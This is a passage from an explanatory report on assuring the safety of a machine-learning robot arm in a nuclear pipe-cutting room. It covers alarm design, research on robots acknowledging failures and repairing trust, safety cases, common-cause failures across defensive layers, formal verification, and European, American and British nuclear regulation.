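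The students risked nothing, and the time and effort needed to respond to an alarm probably matter too. A worker may keep stepping back from the arm even if most alarms are false, because it takes a second. She is less likely to keep putting on a protective suit to inspect a robot that turns out to be fine.

Graded warnings give people more information than a single alarm. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that used colours or a synthetic voice to indicate how likely a problem was. They found that such alarms can help people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

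The pipe robot could use its high threshold for an urgent alarm and its low one for a caution. Per 1,000 jobs, the urgent alarm would be true 30 times and false about 10 times. Scores between the two thresholds would trigger about 15 true cautions and 133 false ones. The supervisor would then know that about three in four urgent alarms are true, but only one in ten cautions. She could act on urgent alarms immediately and check the cameras when she gets a caution.

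She may learn to ignore all cautions, even though they cover a third of the failures the monitor catches. The robot should therefore not depend on her response for anything it must do to protect a person nearby.

### Acknowledging a failure

After a robot fails, people need to know that it has failed and what to do. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns with it to place the pieces. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

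For 18 participants it failed in the same way each time, and for the other 36 in three different ways. Everyone experienced three levels of failure awareness, meaning how much the robot appeared to know about its mistake:

- With no awareness, it carried on without comment.
- With partial awareness, it apologised that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing.
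- With full awareness, it named the mistake, apologised and, unless it had only frozen, corrected it.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Varied failures did not reduce trust significantly more than repeated ones (p = 0.36), although the paper's abstract suggests that they did. Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent than repeated ones after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third.

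Whether the robot showed awareness of its failure made a clearer difference to trust. After a wrong placement or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the problem, but full awareness was not significantly better than partial awareness. After a freeze, awareness had no significant effect, and several participants had regarded the freeze as normal processing time.

The comments show that silence can cause problems apart from its effect on trust. One participant "didn't know what I should do next", and another thought the robot's wrong placement meant they had misread the puzzle. A worker in the pipe room could also doubt her own judgement when the robot smoothly puts a contaminated pipe in the container for clean metal.

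The robot combined the apology, the explanation and the correction, so the study can't separate their effects. The robot could also identify its failures only because the researchers had scripted them. A real robot can acknowledge only the failures it detects. If the pipe robot reports 40 of its 50 failures, workers may come to take silence as a sign of success and overlook the other 10.

### A second chance

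*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracks people's trust in a robot through successes, failures and apologies. Thirty people from a university worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. After each failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

| Average trust, out of 100 | Delivering bricks | Counting stock |
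|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of lost trust recovered | 44% | 38% |

After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would have after two. Every failure came with an apology, so we can't tell how many would have agreed without one. Some of the recovery in the table might also have happened anyway.

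The apology improved ratings of the robot's warmth more than ratings of its competence. After the failed delivery, it brought warmth back to the high 70s, above its level before participants worked with the robot, while competence recovered only to the low 60s. Some participants who were initially sceptical of robots wanted immediate action or an explanation rather than an apology, particularly on a busy construction site.

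Naderi and colleagues suggest that after two failures in a row, a robot should switch to another mode, for example by asking a person to confirm its next step. That is sensible for the pipe robot too, though two failures in a row wouldn't prove that it had got worse. Even if its failure rate stayed at 5% and failures were independent, there would be a 38% chance of two in a row at some point in 200 jobs.

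### What repairs trust

Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual ways of repairing trust: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. The same researchers later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempting a repair with making no attempt. The comparison matters because trust may recover on its own, as it did in the betting study once the robot succeeded. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful", as Esterwood says in Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*.

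Trust is even harder to repair after repeated failures. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, none of the strategies tested fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, denials and promises also made a human-like robot seem less honest than a machine-like one, so there is little reason to give the pipe robot a human-like face.

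A robot's promise to do better can raise trust, but breaking that promise can lower it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than a simple explanation did. They cite another, by Nesset and colleagues, in which trust fell further when the robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it did not respond. *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, similarly found that a broken promise lowered trust significantly compared with a general apology.

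A robot that still fails on 5% of jobs will eventually break a promise never to drop another pipe. Even if it promised only to complete the next 20 jobs, it would have a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Having a robot deny its failures has little benefit. *I don't believe you* (2019), a study of 82 people, found that participants were more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied fault after a failure presented as a breach of integrity. Denying a real failure would also misinform workers about a hazard.

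Corrective action is more promising because it can change the robot's record as well as people's opinion of it. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which robots that corrected their own mistakes restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. But a robot that immediately reaches for a dropped pipe could hit someone who has bent down to look at it. The robot should wait for approval unless the team has confirmed that nobody is in the room.

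### When trust should stay low

These studies mostly count a rise in trust as a success, but whether more trust is better depends on the robot's record. Suppose a robot succeeds with 70% of heavy pipes. A worker who expected 95% sees it drop one and lowers her estimate to 75%, which is close to the true rate. An apology that raised her estimate to 90% would make her more likely to stand too near the next heavy pipe.

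Trust can also fall too far. If one failure lowers the supervisor's estimate for ordinary pipes from 95% to 60%, she needs to see the robot's record on those pipes. That would raise her estimate without appealing to her sympathy.

Apologies may have little effect on average across many experiments, but that average doesn't show how they affect people in an emergency. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which the timing of the trust repair affected how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. If the robot is still likely to lead people the wrong way, a well-timed apology could put them in danger.

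Trust should therefore recover only as fast as the evidence improves. If the robot drops a heavy pipe and the team fits new gripper pads, nine successful heavy lifts in a row would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen below 30%. It would take 59 in a row to show that the rate was below 5%. Until then, the robot's messages can state that it has new pads, but not that the problem is solved.

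### What the pipe robot should report

The rule for the pipe room is to report what happened, what danger remains and what the record supports, and never to promise more than that. The messages could look like this:

| When | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before a job | The record with this kind of pipe | "Heavy pipe. 6 drops in 20 trials. Stay outside." |
| Caution | What looks wrong and where to look | "Grip uncertain. Check camera 2." |
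| Urgent alarm | The danger and what to do | "Pipe may fall. Keep clear of the arm." |
| After a failure | What happened, what is still dangerous and whether anyone knows the cause | "Pipe dropped beside the blade. Arm stopped but still has power. Cause unknown. Stay outside." |

The first message should include the number of trials because there is little data on heavy pipes. Only about 4 in every 200 jobs involve one, so most of the evidence has to come from trials in the clean mock-up. Six drops in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. The workers don't need that range before every job, but the supervisor should have it when she decides which pipes to give the robot.

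After a failure, the robot can apologize briefly, but only after giving the safety information. If the monitor can't identify the cause, the message should state that the cause is unknown rather than give a plausible explanation, because a wrong one could lead someone to inspect the gripper when the fault is in the blade.

No message should tell the workers it is safe to enter just because no alarm has sounded. Permission to enter should still depend on the locked door and the workers' keys.

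## Making the safety case and judging it

A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking the robot is safe. Someone who didn't design the robot should be able to check those reasons before anyone enters the pipe room. The case starts with a claim, such as "the robot is safe enough for this work in this room", and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be settled with evidence. It also includes an argument for why the smaller claims together support the larger one, the assumptions made, such as that only two workers have access to the room, and the doubts that remain.

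A folder of test reports contains evidence but no argument, so a reader can't tell which claims the tests support.

### Guidance from York and UL

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages of work that lead to a safety case, from defining where the robot will operate to verifying the finished system. The main argument is that the robot is safe within its operating conditions and remains safe enough outside them. For the pipe robot, situations outside those conditions would include a 20-kilogram pipe or a failed lamp. The team would have to show that the robot recognises each one and has a safe response.

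The description of the operating conditions needs the right level of detail. In one SACE example, a description of an office mentions doors but not their material, although a laser sensor may fail to detect a glass door. Similarly, a description of the pipe room that mentions workers but not their protective suits could be too vague.

SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a situation combined with a decision by the robot. An example for the pipe room could be "the radio link has just returned, a worker is leaning over the blade, and the robot decides to resume cutting". The team also has to justify its confidence that the list of scenarios is complete. But SACE doesn't define "sufficiently safe", and it covers only the work done before the robot enters service.

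For parts that use machine learning, SACE refers to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages cover the scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For example, if a camera system has to detect workers in every suit used on site, the training data should include those suits, and the final tests should use images that the developers kept out of training.

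AMLAS is harder to apply to a VLA. The University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) considers machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context, not for controlling a whole system from end to end. A VLA controls the whole robot, so its safety requirements are nearly as broad as the robot's own. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn from rewards. This makes the safety argument better organised, but it doesn't make the policy itself easier to inspect.

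UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and UL includes mining vehicles in its scope. It lists topics that a safety case must address. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard provides criteria for assessing a case but doesn't prescribe what the case should look like. It also sets no pass/fail level of safety, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. A team that follows the standard will therefore have considered the right topics, but its robot could still be too dangerous.

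### A short case for the pipe room

The team's main claim could be that two workers can enter the room to change tools at an acceptable risk, as long as the robot handles only steel pipes of up to 15 kilograms. Five kinds of evidence would support it:

| Evidence | What it supports | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | The team has considered falling pipes, a frozen arm, an unexpected restart and an undetected worker | There may be hazards nobody thought of |
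| Test results | The robot probably fails on 1% to 14% of jobs | The trials can't establish very low rates of injury |
| Monitor performance | Alarms catch about 80% of failures | Only about 50% of failures trigger an alarm early enough to prevent a slip |
| Physical limits | The door stays locked until the arm is empty and still, and the motors can't start while a worker has a key | Someone may prop the door open or enter without a key |
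| Worker trust | After a briefing, the workers' estimates are close to the robot's record with each kind of pipe | Months without an accident may make them careless |

The safety claim depends mostly on controlling access with the door and the keys. The test results matter mainly because each failure may give someone a reason to go in.

Writing the case also shows that the door would stay locked indefinitely if the arm froze, because a frozen arm can't put down its pipe. Somebody would eventually override the lock, perhaps with a half-cut pipe still hanging overhead. If this happens five times in every 200 jobs, the team needs a separate claim about rescue entries. The evidence for that claim could include ways to support the pipe from outside and lock off the arm's power, and a limit on the rescuers' radiation dose.

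### Why the layers' failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose that, without protection, the arm would move towards a worker on 1,000 occasions. A camera system that detects people misses 5% of these occasions, the policy's monitor misses 10%, and the supervisor, watching on a screen, misses 20%. If these failures were independent, all three would miss one occasion in 1,000 (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20).

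But all three depend on the same camera. Suppose a dirty lens defeats them together on 1% of occasions, and their overall miss rates stay the same. The chance that all three miss is then

c + (1 − c) × q₁q₂q₃

where c is 0.01, and the q's are the miss rates with a clean lens, about 4.0%, 9.1% and 19.2%. The result is 10.7 occasions in 1,000, nearly eleven times as many:

| Layer | Misses | Occasions left if failures are independent | Occasions left with the shared camera |
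|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that detects people | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| Monitor | 10% | 5 | 14 |
| Supervisor | 20% | 1 | 11 |
| Workers' keys | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The supervisor removes only about a fifth of the remaining risk, although it appears to remove 80%. Even a monitor that caught everything when the lens was clean would leave about 10 occasions. If the team checked the lens before every visit and reduced the dirty-lens occasions to 0.1%, fewer than 2 would remain. A laser scanner might also help, but the same dust could cover it.

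The keys work independently of the camera, but only if workers use them. If workers trust the arm so much that they bypass the keys on 1% of visits, this layer fails at least ten times as often as the team assumed. The same overtrust could lead the supervisor to stop watching the screen.

Identical robots can also fail together. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, warns of common-cause failure when several facilities use the same AI system. The paper recommends independent layers of defence so that safety never depends entirely on any one layer.

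### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design follows a stated rule in every case its model covers. One method, model checking, works through all the states that a program can reach. The pipe robot's restart logic is small enough for this. The link is up or down, the door is locked or unlocked, each of the two keys is in the panel or out of it, and the arm's motors are on or off, which makes 32 combinations. The team could try to prove that

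always: motors on → key 1 in panel and key 2 in panel

If the robot simply resumed work when the link returned, the checker would find a counterexample in which the motors start while a worker still has a key. The proof would succeed once the restart required both keys, but it would not show that every worker takes a key or that the switch cuts the power.

Proofs about neural networks are much more limited. Engineers can sometimes prove that slightly brighter or darker pixels won't change a network's answer for a particular image, but such proofs become very difficult for networks as large as a VLA. More fundamentally, proving that a network detects every worker would require a mathematical definition of which images contain a worker, and nobody has one.

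The team can still prove useful facts about the programs around the policy. For example, it can prove that a simple program that caps speed commands at 0.25 metres per second will never pass on a higher one, whatever the network outputs. The team would have to test separately whether the motors follow the commands.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, and several match hazards on the team's list: a machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it holds, or become dangerous when a communication link fails or returns. A machine with self-evolving behaviour that can work autonomously must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must enable software-based safety systems in such machines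 to record data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

The strictest assessment procedures, which involve an outside body, apply to safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before installation. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations wanted to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months, partly because of such uncertainty. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment is essential for machines whose safety depends on AI. In their updated 2026 position, the associations no longer asked for that delay.

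Nuclear machinery is exempt only if compliance could undermine the safety of the nuclear installation, so the pipe robot would not automatically be exempt.

In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed how the European Union's AI Act applies to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products start on the same date, so machinery has not received a longer delay. How much protection the change preserves will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

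US law makes employers mainly responsible for workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on machinery still apply. Employers generally have to isolate a machine from its energy supply and lock it off before servicing it. Routine minor tool changes during production can be exempt if other measures protect workers effectively. A control switch doesn't count as isolation, so the pipe room's keys would have to lock off the power itself during repairs. None of these rules requires the employer to write a safety case.

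### What nuclear regulators have accepted so far

British nuclear regulation requires a safety case. Operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives the pipe-room team a legal test of "safe enough" but no numerical threshold.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examined two uses of AI to interpret images in a seven-month project with more than 20 people from ten organisations (ONR, 2026). *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) reports that participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would conflict with existing rules. But the findings are not a formal regulatory position, and they do not amount to approval for a learned policy to control a robot arm near people. According to the report, there are few examples of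 AI in operation at nuclear sites, especially in safety-related roles. ONR also took part in a five-year research project on nuclear robots and how to structure the safety arguments for them (ONR, 2024).

The joint paper by the three regulators suggests that AI may need more scrutiny when its failure would be more serious and people have less time to check its output. The pipe robot would need a lot of scrutiny for both reasons. The paper recommends using the simplest suitable technology and, where AI is useful, combining it with simpler systems that keep unknown failures from causing harm. Using a key switch alongside a learned policy fits this advice.

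The regulators also suggest that when a robot replaces workers at a glovebox, the risk of damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the reduction in radiation dose. That may be true for a robot handling smooth containers, but Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's warning about sharp waste is a good reason to check each task separately.

WiredGov's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a trial in which a four-legged robot called Spot entered a restricted area at the British nuclear site and collected a swab of blue chalk, which stood in for contamination. Sellafield Ltd's account, published under the same title, mentions touch feedback for precise handling, which suggests that a person guided the tool. The trial therefore supports using robots to keep people out of contaminated areas but provides little evidence about autonomous decisions.

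The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still preparing to review AI when it published its plan for 2023–2027. It expected licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023).

### When to reopen the case

A safety case can become wrong even if nobody edits it. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists software updates, unforeseen changes in the surroundings and unexpected situations among the causes. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to test whether the case still holds. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* reports that the 2023 edition defined one kind of indicator more precisely and added requirements for what an autonomous vehicle does after an incident.

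The pipe-room team could count how often someone has to enter the room after a failure. Its safety case assumes five such entries in every 200 jobs. If that rate were right, there would be twelve or more entries in 200 jobs only about 0.5% of the time, so the team should reopen the case if it counts twelve, even if nobody has been hurt. It should also reopen the case after any injury, near miss or unexplained movement, or if it finds the door propped open.

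Any change that would make the team review its hazard list, such as heavier pipes or a retrained policy, also reopens the safety case, as does a move to another room. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that a 2023 pilot project recommended treating existing training data as inadequate whenever an AI system moves to a new operation.

Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a "substantial" modification to a machine generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protective measures. An employer that retrains a robot's policy could therefore become responsible for much more than the new software.

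### Cases that confirm what their authors want

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson, who developed STPA, has warned about this confirmation bias. An example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

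One remedy is to have a reviewer try to show that the system is unsafe. For example, the reviewer could spend a day looking for a way for a worker to be under the arm while the motors have power. The team would record each attempt and what prevented it, or change the design if nothing did. SACE calls for further argument and evidence about how much confidence each important part of the safety case deserves, but this is a weaker check if the same people write both the case and the further argument.

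The team can also decide in advance which results would prove it wrong, such as twelve entries in 200 jobs, so that it can't explain them away later. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", which would be easier for the people doing the work to read and challenge. The two workers should review the case too, because they probably know whether people actually return the keys after every visit.

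An independent reviewer helps only if they can get the information they need and refuse approval. A reviewer who reports to the manager whose schedule depends on the robot will be under pressure to accept a weak safety argument. The authority to refuse approval should therefore belong to someone outside that manager's control.
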